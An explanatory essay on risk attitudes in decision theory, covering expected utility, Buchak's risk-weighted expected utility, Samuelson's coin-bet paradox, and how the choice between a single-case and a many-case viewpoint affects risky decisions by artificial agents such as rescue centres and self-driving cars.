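# Whether an agent's point of view affects what it should choose under risk

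## What a point of view can change in a risky choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of its options depend on things it does not know. A choice is risky when the agent can assign a probability to each possible outcome. Theorists usually take the agent as given. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that they often neglect to ask who the relevant agent is, although the answer determines how large a decision they should analyse.

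A patient who picks a treatment takes the first-person view and sees the choice as a single decision of her own. An official who writes the guideline for that treatment takes the impersonal view, which is nobody's in particular, and sees the choice as one of thousands of similar choices that the guideline will settle. The risk-bearer, anyone whom the result will harm or help, may be the person deciding or somebody else. All of these people can agree on how likely and how good each outcome would be and still favour different options.

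### Two treatments

An example from Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) illustrates the room for disagreement. A patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each remaining year equally. Treatment 1 will certainly shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all.

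The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For Treatment 2 this is 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.8 years, against −2 years for Treatment 1. A risk-neutral patient ranks options by expected value alone, so she chooses Treatment 2. But a patient who takes it will lose either 18 years or none, never the average of 1.8. A patient who would rather rule out losing 18 years may accept the certain loss of 2, and Thoma finds neither choice intuitively irrational.

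The patient's caution is pure risk aversion, meaning that she accepts less expected value for a safer option even though every further unit of the good matters equally to her. Economists find another kind of caution easier to explain. Suppose someone prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300, which has an expected value of £150. He may do so because each further pound is worth less to him than the last, so that the first £100 would do more for him than the next £200. This doesn't explain the patient's choice, because she values the eighteenth year as much as the first.

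### Two meanings of "utility"

Whether the standard theory can accommodate such a patient depends on what "utility" means. Under expected utility theory, an agent assigns each outcome *o* a probability *p(o)* and a number *u(o)*, its utility, and should choose the option with the highest total of *p(o)* × *u(o)*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes two views of what these numbers are. Some theorists take utility to be a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire or how good an outcome seems to the agent. Others, including many mid-twentieth-century decision theorists and most economists today, treat it as only a convenient way to represent preferences.

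The view that utility merely represents preferences rests on a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order she does. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not run in circles. Given a best, a middling and a worst option, she must be indifferent between the middling one and some gamble between the other two. And mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others must never reverse her ranking of them. These conditions don't require the utility numbers to measure how much she values anything.

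For expected utility to favour Treatment 1, the disutility of losing 18 years must be more than ten times that of losing 2 years, because it is weighted by a probability of only one tenth. The patient values 18 years at exactly nine times 2 years. If utility measures value, then no permissible function favours Treatment 1, and the theory requires her to be risk neutral about life-years. If utility only represents preferences, a function with a ratio of eleven to one is permissible. Its curvature reflects both her caution and her valuation, so the theory allows her to be purely risk averse.

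People confuse the two meanings of utility in practice. Health economists count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good it is to spend them in a given state of health. They intend QALYs to measure value, so losing two should be twice as bad as losing one. One method for finding the weights, the standard gamble, infers them from choices that people make or say they would make under risk. Thoma points out that this inference works only if those people are risk neutral. Otherwise, the weights would reflect a cautious respondent's fear of the gamble as well as their judgement about health. She also finds that many moral philosophers and designers of artificial agents assume that utility measures value, which commits them to risk neutrality about value.

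### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has proposed keeping utility as a measure of value and representing the attitude to risk separately. Her risk-weighted expected utility adds a risk function *r* to the usual probabilities and utilities. Order the outcomes of an option from the worst, *o₁*, to the best, *oₙ*, and let *Pₖ* stand for the probability of getting *oₖ* or something better. The option's score is then

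REU = u(o₁) + r(P₂) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(o₃) − u(o₂)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which is the least the chooser can get, and adds each possible improvement in turn. The function *r* determines how much weight an improvement gets, given its probability. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. With r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², Buchak's usual example of a risk-averse function, the less likely an improvement is, the smaller its weight relative to its probability.

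For Treatment 2, the worst outcome is −18, and there is a 90% chance of doing 18 years better. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so the score is −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. Treatment 1 scores higher, at −2. Because utility here just counts life-years, −3.42 is also the gamble's certainty equivalent, meaning this patient would accept a certain loss of up to 3.42 years to avoid the gamble. Even a much less cautious patient would choose Treatment 1, as long as her r(0.9) is below 8/9, or about 0.89.

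The same sum can be rearranged to give each outcome a single weight, as Easwaran (2026) describes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. In the treatment example, the loss of 18 years gets a weight of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, nearly double its probability, and 0.19 × (−18) is again −3.42. But a 10% chance of the best outcome would get a weight of only 0.01. An outcome's influence therefore depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability.

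Easwaran also shows why the theory satisfies stochastic dominance, the common-sense requirement that one option rank higher than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. As long as *r* always rises with probability, every weight is positive, so improving any outcome improves the score.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, considers someone who can keep a dull, stable job with utility 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). If he joins, he is sure of at least 1, with an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of the last 1. A risk-averse chooser gives each of these three gains less weight than its probability, while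 a risk-inclined one, with the weighting function r(p) = √p, gives each more.

| Risk function | Treatment 2 (sure alternative: −2) | Start-up (sure alternative: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p, risk-inclined | −0.92 | 4.88 |
| r(p) = p, risk neutral | −1.80 | 4.01 |
| r(p) = p², risk averse | −3.42 | 3.10 |

In both cases the risk-averse chooser takes the sure option and the other two take the gamble, even though all three agree on the probabilities and on the value of every outcome.

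### Does rationality leave the attitude open?

Buchak claims that all three choosers may be rational. In her view, people cannot determine how to pursue their ends from probabilities and utilities alone. They must also decide how far a good chance of doing well makes up for a small chance of doing badly. A cautious person and an adventurous one may want the same things but pursue them differently.

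Other theorists also allow a range of attitudes to risk, but on different grounds. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley let people assign utility to chances themselves, so a patient can dislike a 10% chance of losing 18 years more than a tenth as much as she dislikes the loss itself. *What is risk aversion* contrasts this with what it describes as the orthodox treatment, which identifies risk aversion about a good with the shape of a person's utility function for amounts of it. Paul Weirich counts an act's riskiness as a drawback in itself. He allows different degrees of caution but rules out a taste for risk.

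Buchak's theory has drawn several objections. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have both pointed out drawbacks. Thoma (2018), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that for an agent who takes her future risky choices into account, the theory's recommendations are approximately the same as those of expected utility theory. Some philosophers hold that risk neutrality is a duty in moral choices, even if reason alone would permit caution.

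In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao defends that duty. He imagines ten hikers trapped by an avalanche. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving all ten, and another will certainly save four. Zhao grants that a rational person may prefer the safe plan when considering the case on its own. But nearly everyone would prefer the risky plan as a policy for many such cases, and he argues that this preference should govern each rescue.

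Much depends on that last step. Zhao concedes that telling a risk-averse person how improbable a bad run is may beg the question, since risk aversion consists in giving bad outcomes disproportionate weight. So he needs a principle that ties the single choice to the series, and someone who rejects that principle can remain cautious when choosing only once. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, defends the same duty by arguing that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible empirical assumptions. On this theory, an agent weighs what her act is evidence for as well as what it causes. His argument applies only to those who accept evidential decision theory, which many decision theorists reject.

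### What changes with the viewpoint

If everyone were risk neutral, a change of viewpoint would seldom matter. Expected values add up, so the option with the highest expected value in one case also has the highest expected total over ten thousand separate cases. Everyone would also have the same attitude to risk. A person who cared only about her own contribution would still rank her options the same way, because her expected contribution is the expected value of the outcome minus the expected value of what would have happened without her, and the second amount is the same for every option.

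When choices affect one another, point of view can matter even if everyone is risk neutral. Thoma gives the example of driving in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021). Someone choosing for one car must take all other cars' behaviour as fixed, while someone choosing for all of them can look for the driving styles that are safest together. When choices don't affect one another, point of view matters only if someone is not risk neutral. It can then change how many choices the chooser considers together, whose attitude to risk applies, and whether the chooser values the outcome or her own part in it.

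A cautious person may choose differently when she considers many choices together than when she considers one alone. Suppose an official must choose one treatment for 10,000 patients whose outcomes are independent. Under Treatment 1, the patients will lose 20,000 years of life in total. Under Treatment 2, they will lose 18,000 on average, with roughly a one in ten thousand chance of losing more than 20,000. If the official cares about the total and has the risk function r(p) = p², she chooses Treatment 2, because she scores it at about −1.83 years per patient, against −2 for Treatment 1. For a single patient, she would have scored Treatment 2 at −3.42 and rejected it.

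The reversal depends on the patients' outcomes being independent. If one hidden flaw in the drug determined every patient's outcome, she would face a 10% chance of losing 180,000 years, and the large number of patients would not reduce that risk. The same issue of scale underlies what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whether a machine such as a self-driving car decides on behalf of its user or of the designers and regulators who control many such machines.

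A point of view can also bring in another person's attitude to risk, even when there is only one choice to make. A risk-neutral doctor might have to choose for an unconscious patient whom she knows to be cautious. Both accept that Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of going wrong, and they value the years at stake the same way. Treatment 2 is worth −1.8 under the doctor's attitude, so she should choose it, but −3.42 under the patient's, so she should not. If both already accept the same probabilities, more facts about the drug would not settle which attitude she should use. She needs a rule for choosing on someone else's behalf, which might let her follow her own attitude, require her to follow the patient's, or set one attitude for everyone.

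The remaining change is in what the chooser is cautious about. Suppose a patient has an even chance of losing 10 years of life or none, whatever anyone does. One drug will add a year to her life either way. Another will give back 3 years if the loss occurs and do nothing otherwise. A doctor who cares how the patient fares should prefer the second drug, which has the better expected result (a loss of 3.5 years against 4) and the milder worst case (a loss of 7 years against 9). But a doctor who is risk averse about her own contribution compares a certain gain of 1 year with an even chance of 3 years or nothing. With r(p) = p², she scores the first drug at 1 and the second at 0.75, so she picks the first. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that benevolence is at bottom a desire for the world to be better, and that a desire to make a difference,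 which people easily mistake for benevolence, can conflict with it in choices like this one.

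## Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet and wanted a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson offered his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss. They could choose a side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague, a distinguished scholar, declined. He said he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but that he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson published the story in *Risk and Uncertainty* in 1963, with a proof that expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences under a certain condition. Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since then, according to Whelan's *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024), so the bet was worth roughly $2,000 against $1,000 in today's money.

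Each bet has an expected gain of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = $50, so a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer of the hundred tosses, and the chance of that is about one in 2,300. He could lose at most $10,000 and win at most $20,000.

The colleague said he would be virtually sure to come out ahead after a hundred tosses. Samuelson answered that a high chance of gain can't justify a bet by itself, because the improbable loss may be very large. Samuelson examined a rule that would fit the colleague's reasoning: prefer whichever option will more probably leave you better off. Someone who followed it would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose gamble X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large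 loss, and gamble Z, which is independent of X, is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. Under the rule, X is better than no gamble, and no gamble is better than Z. But Z gives a better result than X about three times in four, so Z is also better than X.

### Samuelson's theorem

Let u(w) be the utility of having wealth w. The theorem applies if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth that the earlier bets could leave him with, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. At each of these levels,

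½u(w + 200) + ½u(w − 100) < u(w)

Whatever the results of the first ninety-nine bets, the colleague's wealth will still be in this range, where one more bet lowers his expected utility. Since this holds for every possible set of results, it also holds on average when they are weighted by their probabilities. A hundred bets therefore have a lower expected utility than ninety-nine. By the same reasoning, ninety-nine have a lower expected utility than ninety-eight, and so on down to one bet and none. So he should like no bets best and a hundred least.

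Samuelson's informal version of the proof began with the first bet. He treated accepting it as a mistake that accepting a second would compound. Buchak objected that a person might sensibly accept a first bet if he knew that more would follow. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, answers this objection by starting from the last bet, which has no more bets after it, and working backwards.

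### When the refusal depends on wealth

Someone must be very cautious to refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Suppose the colleague's utility for a gain of x dollars is −2^(−x/100), so that each further loss of $100 doubles how bad his position is. Not betting has a utility of −1. One bet has an expected utility of ½ × (−¼) + ½ × (−2) = −1.125, so he refuses it, and he would do the same at any other level of wealth. With a hundred bets, he has a 1 in 2^100 chance of losing every toss, which has a utility of −2^100. That outcome alone contributes −1 to the expected utility, as much as not betting, and every other outcome lowers the total further, so he refuses the hundred bets too. He would pay about $17 to avoid one bet and about $1,700 to avoid a hundred.

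Other utility functions that meet Samuelson's condition have similarly extreme consequences. Thoma calculates that if the colleague were $2,000 richer, an extra dollar would add at most 0.2% as much utility as it would if he were $100 poorer. She also cites a result from the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that the colleague should refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

If he would refuse the bet only at some levels of wealth, the theorem does not apply. Suppose that each dollar below his present wealth matters two and a half times as much to him as each dollar above it. One bet then has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses. Two bets give him a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. Their expected utility is 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts. Both choices maximise expected utility. But with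 the same utility function and another $100 in the bank, he would accept the single bet too, because losing it would only return him to his original wealth.

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that expected utility maximisers commonly accept a series of good bets that they would refuse singly. Ross's condition, as Zhao states it, is that the badness of losses grows more slowly than any exponential function as the losses mount. This rules out the doubling function above. Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, gives a related condition in terms of absolute risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person at a given level of wealth dislikes bets of a fixed size. If this aversion falls to zero at extremes of wealth and debt, the person will rank long enough series by their expected value.

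Whelan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the utility functions that economists use most, on which absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer. With the function −1/w, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of the colleague's bets but $1,103 to accept eleven. Anyone too poor to accept one would therefore also refuse eleven, though he might accept either if he were richer. Much of the increase is due to the size of the possible loss, since a person could lose $1,100 on eleven bets and this function makes ruin infinitely bad. Ross's condition excludes such functions, so the two results are compatible. Whether an expected utility maximiser can agree with the colleague depends on how bad extreme losses would be for him, however unlikely they are.

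### Theories that side with the colleague

Some economists blame expected utility theory for the conflict. Chew and Epstein (1988), in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles*, show that under more general theories, a risk-averse person can refuse a single gamble at every level of wealth yet accept many independent copies of it.

Buchak's risk-weighted theory has this feature. Suppose the colleague values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so he refuses it, but he accepts any package of three or more bets. A hundred bets are worth about $4,155 to him. (Thoma gives $4,004.56, but the exact binomial probabilities yield the higher figure.) The table compares him with the chooser for whom each loss of $100 doubles how bad things are. The last two columns give certainty equivalents, where a negative amount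 means the chooser would pay that much to avoid the bets.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Chance of a loss | Worth with utility −2^(−x/100) | Worth with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | −$17 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | −$34 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | 12.5% | −$51 | $9.38 |
| 10 | $500 | 17% | −$170 | $236 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% | −$1,699 | $4,155 |

Each additional bet lowers the value of the package by $17 for the first chooser, however many bets he already has. For the second chooser, the hundredth bet raises the value by about $46, because a win on it might make up for a loss on another bet. If the second chooser already knew how the other ninety-nine bets had turned out, the hundredth would be worth −$25 to him.

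Samuelson's proof rules out this change in value. It relies on the premise that if a person would rather not add a bet whatever the results of the earlier ones, he would also rather not add it before he knows those results. Stefánsson calls this premise Event-Wise Dominance. He argues that people who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to reject it, so relying on it begs the question against them. A cautious person may care about how widely the possible results are spread, which he can't see by considering them one at a time.

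### A life as one long series

People usually face gambles one by one, over years, rather than in a package of a hundred, so Thoma imagines that the colleague is offered the bet once a day for a hundred days. If he is a resolute chooser, he adopts the plan he likes best at the outset, which is to accept every bet, and sticks to it even on days when he would rather refuse. If he is a sophisticated chooser, he decides afresh each day, taking into account what he predicts he will do later. He knows he will refuse on the last day, which in effect makes the ninety-ninth bet the last one, so he will refuse that too. Reasoning back to the first day, he refuses every bet and ends up with nothing. Beforehand, he would have paid up to the full $4,155 to bind himself to accept them all.

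Defenders of theories like Buchak's often favour resolute choice because it avoids such losses. Thoma argues that resolute choice also removes most of the caution that the theories were meant to justify. People should describe a decision by including everything that could change their choice. Future gambles can change the choice of a resolute person with the risk function p², so she should consider them together with the present one.

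The gambles need not be alike, because the risk function applies to the total value of everything at stake. Thoma's example is a commuter who can cycle, which always takes the same time, or catch a train that may be early or late. Suppose the train has the same odds and utilities as the colleague's bet. A commuter who considers two journeys together will cycle, but she will take the train if she also considers a third journey or a similar gamble on where to have lunch. As she considers more small, independent gambles together, the average score per gamble approaches their average expected value. If she considers her whole life, she will treat small risks almost as a risk-neutral person would.

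A defender of Buchak could let people consider each choice by itself, or drop the demand that they be resolute. Thoma replies that the theory would then give little guidance, since someone with the colleague's preferences could accept any number of the bets, from none to all. The risk function would also no longer describe a settled trait such as prudence, because a very cautious person who looked far ahead might take gambles that a bolder person refused.

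### One self at a time

In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) accepts for the sake of argument that a rational person should take the long view, but denies that doing so would change what the colleague does. On the first day, the colleague can intend to accept the hundredth bet, but he can't yet make that choice. Stefánsson treats him as a hundred successive selves, each of whom decides on one bet and hopes the others will accept theirs. The last self refuses, whatever the others have done. The one before foresees this and refuses too, and the same reasoning leads all of them to refuse.

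He compares the result to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each act in their own interest and together ruin a shared pasture. Like the herders, the colleague's selves need some outside constraint. The colleague could pay someone to remove his option to refuse later bets, or pay to turn the series into a single purchase.

Stefánsson thinks it can never be rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time, so he rejects resolute choice. He adds that anyone who recommends resolute choice to the colleague's selves will struggle to explain why separate people shouldn't also be resolute in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other though both would gain from cooperating. If Stefánsson is right, Thoma's worry about unpredictability disappears, since the colleague will refuse each bet whether he takes the long view or the short one.

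This reasoning works only if the colleague knows which bet is the last. Thoma notes that if there is always some chance of another offer, backward induction has no final bet to start from, and even a sophisticated chooser may accept. The colleague must also have no other unresolved risks. Thoma suspects that he was already gambling on less favourable terms by keeping some of his retirement savings in shares. Suppose the value of those shares has a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) of $1,500. With r(p) = p², a single independent coin bet would then add about $46 to the value of his position, although the same bet alone would be worth −$25. His last self would therefore accept it, so his earlier selves could not reason back from a final refusal.

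### How long the long run must be

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, questions how far the convergence with risk neutrality extends. His main example is a donor with $50 to spend on preventing blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. She can pay for surgery that will certainly cure one person, or support lobbying for clean water, which has a 1% chance of curing 101 people and otherwise achieves nothing. Lobbying has the higher expected value, at 1.01 cures.

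A donor whose utility is the square root of the number of cures prefers the surgery if she faces the choice up to 2,540 times. A donor with r(p) = p² would have to face it about 320,000 times before she preferred lobbying, not 11 times, as Wilkinson says. Eleven rounds of lobbying have a nearly 90% chance of curing nobody, and they score about 1.1, compared with 11 for the surgery. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, since nobody makes 320,000 donations.

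A rough formula shows why the colleague needed only three bets and the donor needs so many. Let *d* be the risky option's advantage in expected value over a sure alternative, and *s* its standard deviation. With r(p) = p², the number of independent repetitions needed is about (*s*/*d*)² ÷ π. For the coin bet, *s* is $150 and *d* is $50, which gives 2.9. For the lobbying, *s* is about 10 cures and *d* is only 0.01. Long shots that are barely better than the safe option therefore need far more repetitions than even-odds gambles with a good average return.

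Wilkinson finds other cases in which people may still be cautious. If a safe and a risky option have equal expected value, a risk-averse person will prefer the safe one however often she faces the choice. For any fixed number of repetitions, some risk functions are risk-averse enough to favour the safe option every time. A single decision can also have such high stakes that all the small gambles in the rest of a life don't offset its risk. His example is Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons on Japan. If resolute choice is wrong, people near the end of their lives may also be cautious, because they have few gambles left.

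Thoma's claim was about small stakes, so she and Wilkinson can both be right, but they disagree over how much it matters. She thinks a theory that nearly matches expected utility theory on everyday gambles is not a real alternative to it. Wilkinson answers that differences in the gravest decisions are enough to make it one, and that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantianism because the two agree on most everyday choices.

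He also tries to prove that expected utility theory agrees with expected value in the long run whenever absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth, but this claim is too broad. The utility function −2^(−x/100) − 3^(−x/100) has falling absolute risk aversion, yet one of the colleague's bets lowers expected utility from −2 to about −2.68, and every further bet lowers it more. The result still needs some limit, like Ross's, on how quickly losses get worse as they grow.

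### From one life to everyone's choices

One person may never face enough gambles for them to average out, but the series is much longer if we count everyone's choices. Zhao relies partly on this longer series to defend a duty of risk neutrality. In his main case, a deadly disease has infected 1,000 people in a city. The official in charge can choose between a response with a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of saving nobody, and one that will save exactly 400. The risky response has the higher expected value, 500 lives, but an official with r(p) = p² would value it at 250 and choose the safe one.

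If she is instead choosing a policy for a hundred independent outbreaks, the risky policy would save 50,000 people on average and the safe one would save 40,000. Zhao says there is a 2.8% chance that the risky policy would do worse, but his figure includes ties, in which exactly 40 of the risky responses succeed. The chance of it doing strictly worse is about 1.8%. An official with r(p) = p² who cares about the total number of lives saved would prefer the risky policy for eight or more outbreaks.

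Zhao's general principle is that over a long enough series of independent choices, anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk averse will prefer always taking the option with the higher expected value. The choices can all be different. As their number *n* grows, the total advantage grows on average in proportion to *n*, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*n*. He excludes some unusual series, such as one in which a single decision has far higher stakes than all the rest together, and options that violate other moral constraints, including constraints on actively exposing people to a risk of harm.

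Zhao uses resolute choice to connect the official's own choice to the series within one life. Between people, he relies on a form of rule consequentialism, on which each person should follow the rule that would produce the most preferable gamble if everyone followed it. If every official considered only her own outbreak, they might all choose the safe response and together bring about the policy that each of them thinks worse.

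An official might object that she doesn't control what other cities do. Zhao replies that she would be claiming an exception for herself without a special reason, and so failing to regard herself as equal to everyone else in her position.

How much this reply has to establish depends on what she is cautious about. If she cares about the total saved in all the outbreaks, and expects ninety-nine other cities to take the risky response, she won't want an exception. With r(p) = p², adding her risky response to theirs is worth about 486 lives to her, compared with 400 for the safe one. Zhao makes a similar point in a footnote. She will want to deviate only if she expects too few others to take the risk, but then following the rule on her own would not bring about the policy she prefers.

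If she keeps to the first-person view and cares about this one outbreak, knowing that successes elsewhere may offset failures here does not comfort her. Zhao then has to persuade her, by appealing to equality, to take the impersonal view. An official with authority over all the cities would not need persuading to consider the outbreaks together, because she would be choosing the policy for all of them.

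Resolute choice raises a different problem. An official about to retire may have too few decisions left to prefer the risky plan, and Zhao concedes that this part of his argument doesn't apply to her. Two officials of different ages could then face identical outbreaks and have different duties. He answers that past commitments often affect what people should do, as promises do, and that a person who ignores her long-term preferences hardly thinks of herself as one agent persisting through time. He also allowed moderate caution only for the sake of argument, and if allowing it leads to strange results, they may count against caution.

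### Staking everything each time

A series of favourable gambles doesn't always become safer as it gets longer. Suppose someone repeatedly stakes all she has on a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. Each round multiplies the expected value of her holdings by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.22 times what she started with. But she must win all ten to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51^10, or about 0.1%. All of the expected value comes from that one outcome, in which she has 1,024 times her original sum.

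The tosses are independent, as the colleague's were, but the amount at stake in each round depends on the rounds before it. The colleague's gains and losses add up, so later wins can make up for earlier losses, whereas in this series one loss ends everything. Samuelson thought that his colleague really wanted to divide his risk into smaller parts, and that he should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. His expected gain would have been $50, with the same 0.04% chance of a loss, and he could not have lost more than $100.

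Staking everything each time has the reverse effect on a cautious person. If keeping her original sum scores 1, then with r(p) = p² one round scores 0.52 and ten rounds score about 0.0015, so she likes the series even less than the single bet. Zhao's principle doesn't cover this series, because its gambles are not independent. If he is right that she should choose according to the series she prefers, she should refuse to play at all. A risk-neutral person would stake everything in every round.

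## A rescue centre and a self-driving car

Few officials choose one policy for a hundred outbreaks, but software engineers often make similar choices. Whoever programs a self-driving car decides how every car with that software will respond to a given kind of danger. The owner of one car may face that danger once in her life, or never. Thoma's moral proxy problem is the question of on whose behalf the car should decide.

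Self-driving cars, trading programs and nursing robots make decisions without continuous human input, but they can't yet bear moral responsibility for them. Thoma therefore treats each machine as a moral proxy, which decides on behalf of a human agent. A low-level agent is someone who would have faced the single choice if the machine didn't exist, such as a car owner or a local authority that runs a rescue service. A high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, can control many machines at once. A designer who adopts the low-level framing asks what one car should do in one dangerous situation, while one who adopts the high-level framing asks what will happen in all such situations put together.

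Much writing on machine ethics uses a low-level framing without defending it. Between 2016 and 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Thoma notes that the researchers hoped the answers would inform the programming of artificial agents in general, although each question was about a single car.

There are two reasons to think that the level makes no practical difference. The first is that when machines affect one another, users may themselves want a common rule. For example, each owner might choose a setting that favours her own passengers, even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. The second is that when machines don't affect one another, it seems that the right response to one case must also be right for a thousand. Thoma argues that the second reason fails when the outcomes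 are uncertain.

### Risk neutrality in the objective function

Engineers usually start by writing an objective function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the machine's goals. For a self-driving car, it might combine journey time, fuel use and accidents, weighted by importance. The engineers then program or train the car to choose the action with the highest expected score. Thoma finds the same idea in a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines a rational agent as one that maximises its expected performance.

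If the function measures how good the outcomes are, this method makes the machine risk neutral, even if the engineers never discussed risk. Suppose a rescue centre's objective function counts lives saved. A 50% chance of saving three people scores 1.5, so the machine will always choose it over saving one person for certain, which scores 1.

The engineers could make the centre more cautious by having the function use the square root of the number of lives saved. The gamble would then score 0.5 × √3 = 0.87 and the certain rescue would score 1. But the function would then contain an attitude to risk, and the engineers would have to decide whose attitude it should be.

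### One rescue or a hundred

In Thoma's first case, an artificial rescue centre can send its only team to one of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. All other morally relevant factors are equal, and the centre can't draw lots. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators with time to reflect would choose Accident 1, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. A risk-neutral centre would still choose Accident 2, because the expected number of lives saved there is 1.02.

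Now suppose a designer must set one response for a hundred independent cases of the original choice. Always choosing Accident 1 will save exactly 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 will save 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the second policy saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. It is in fact about 0.04%, the same as the chance of losing money on the hundred bets that Samuelson's colleague wanted. The chances match because choosing Accident 2 over Accident 1 either gains two lives or loses one, the same ratio of gain to loss as in each bet. Thoma concludes that always choosing Accident 1 would be unreasonably risk averse.

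A user and a designer can disagree in this way even if they have the same attitude to risk. Suppose both have the risk function r(p) = p². This function values a gamble at the expected lower result of two independent draws, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. For a single rescue, both draws save three people a quarter of the time, so the gamble is worth 0.75 lives, while Accident 1 is worth 1. For a hundred rescues, the gambles together are worth about 141.5 lives, while choosing Accident 1 every time is worth 100. The preference switches to the gamble at three rescues, as it did at three coin bets.

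In the abstract of an earlier talk, Thoma described people's attitudes to small and large gambles as inconsistent, and said that expected utility theory does not identify which of these attitudes should change. In the later chapter, she points out that nobody need be inconsistent, because the user faces only the single choice and the designer only the compound one. The calculation with r(p) = p² shows that even one person who moved from running a rescue centre to designing a hundred of them could hold both views without inconsistency.

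The designer in this example is nearly risk neutral when choosing for a hundred rescues. She would want about a 36% chance of saving three people in each rescue before giving up the certainty of saving one, while a risk-neutral designer would accept anything above 33.3%. For a single rescue, she would want at least a 58% chance.

Someone who compares only the worst possible outcomes will still choose Accident 1 every time, because all one hundred attempts at Accident 2 could fail. To reach risk neutrality from the high-level view, Thoma has to rule out such extreme caution as unreasonable. Most people would probably agree that it is unreasonable when the chance of doing worse is 0.04%.

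### Changing lanes

The second case involves smaller probabilities. A self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway, approaching someone stumbling at the side of the road. A car carrying two people is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way.

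Staying causes 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, to rule out killing two. In a seminar on the same work, she says the simplest rule that would lead to this choice is to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible. She adds that a person could also stay by following a less extreme rule, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

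But giving extra weight to bad outcomes doesn't always make staying in the lane the better choice. With r(p) = p², the weight on a small chance of disaster is roughly double its probability, so staying still scores worse, at about 0.006 weighted deaths against 0.004 for changing lanes. To prefer staying, someone must increase the weight of the rarer disaster by a larger factor than that of the more common one. The function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) does this, because the weight it puts on a single bad outcome is the square root of that outcome's probability. Staying then scores √0.003 = 0.055 weighted deaths, and changing lanes scores 2 × √0.001 = 0.063. Under the same function, Accident 1 is also the better choice in a single rescue, where the gamble is worth 0.88 lives.

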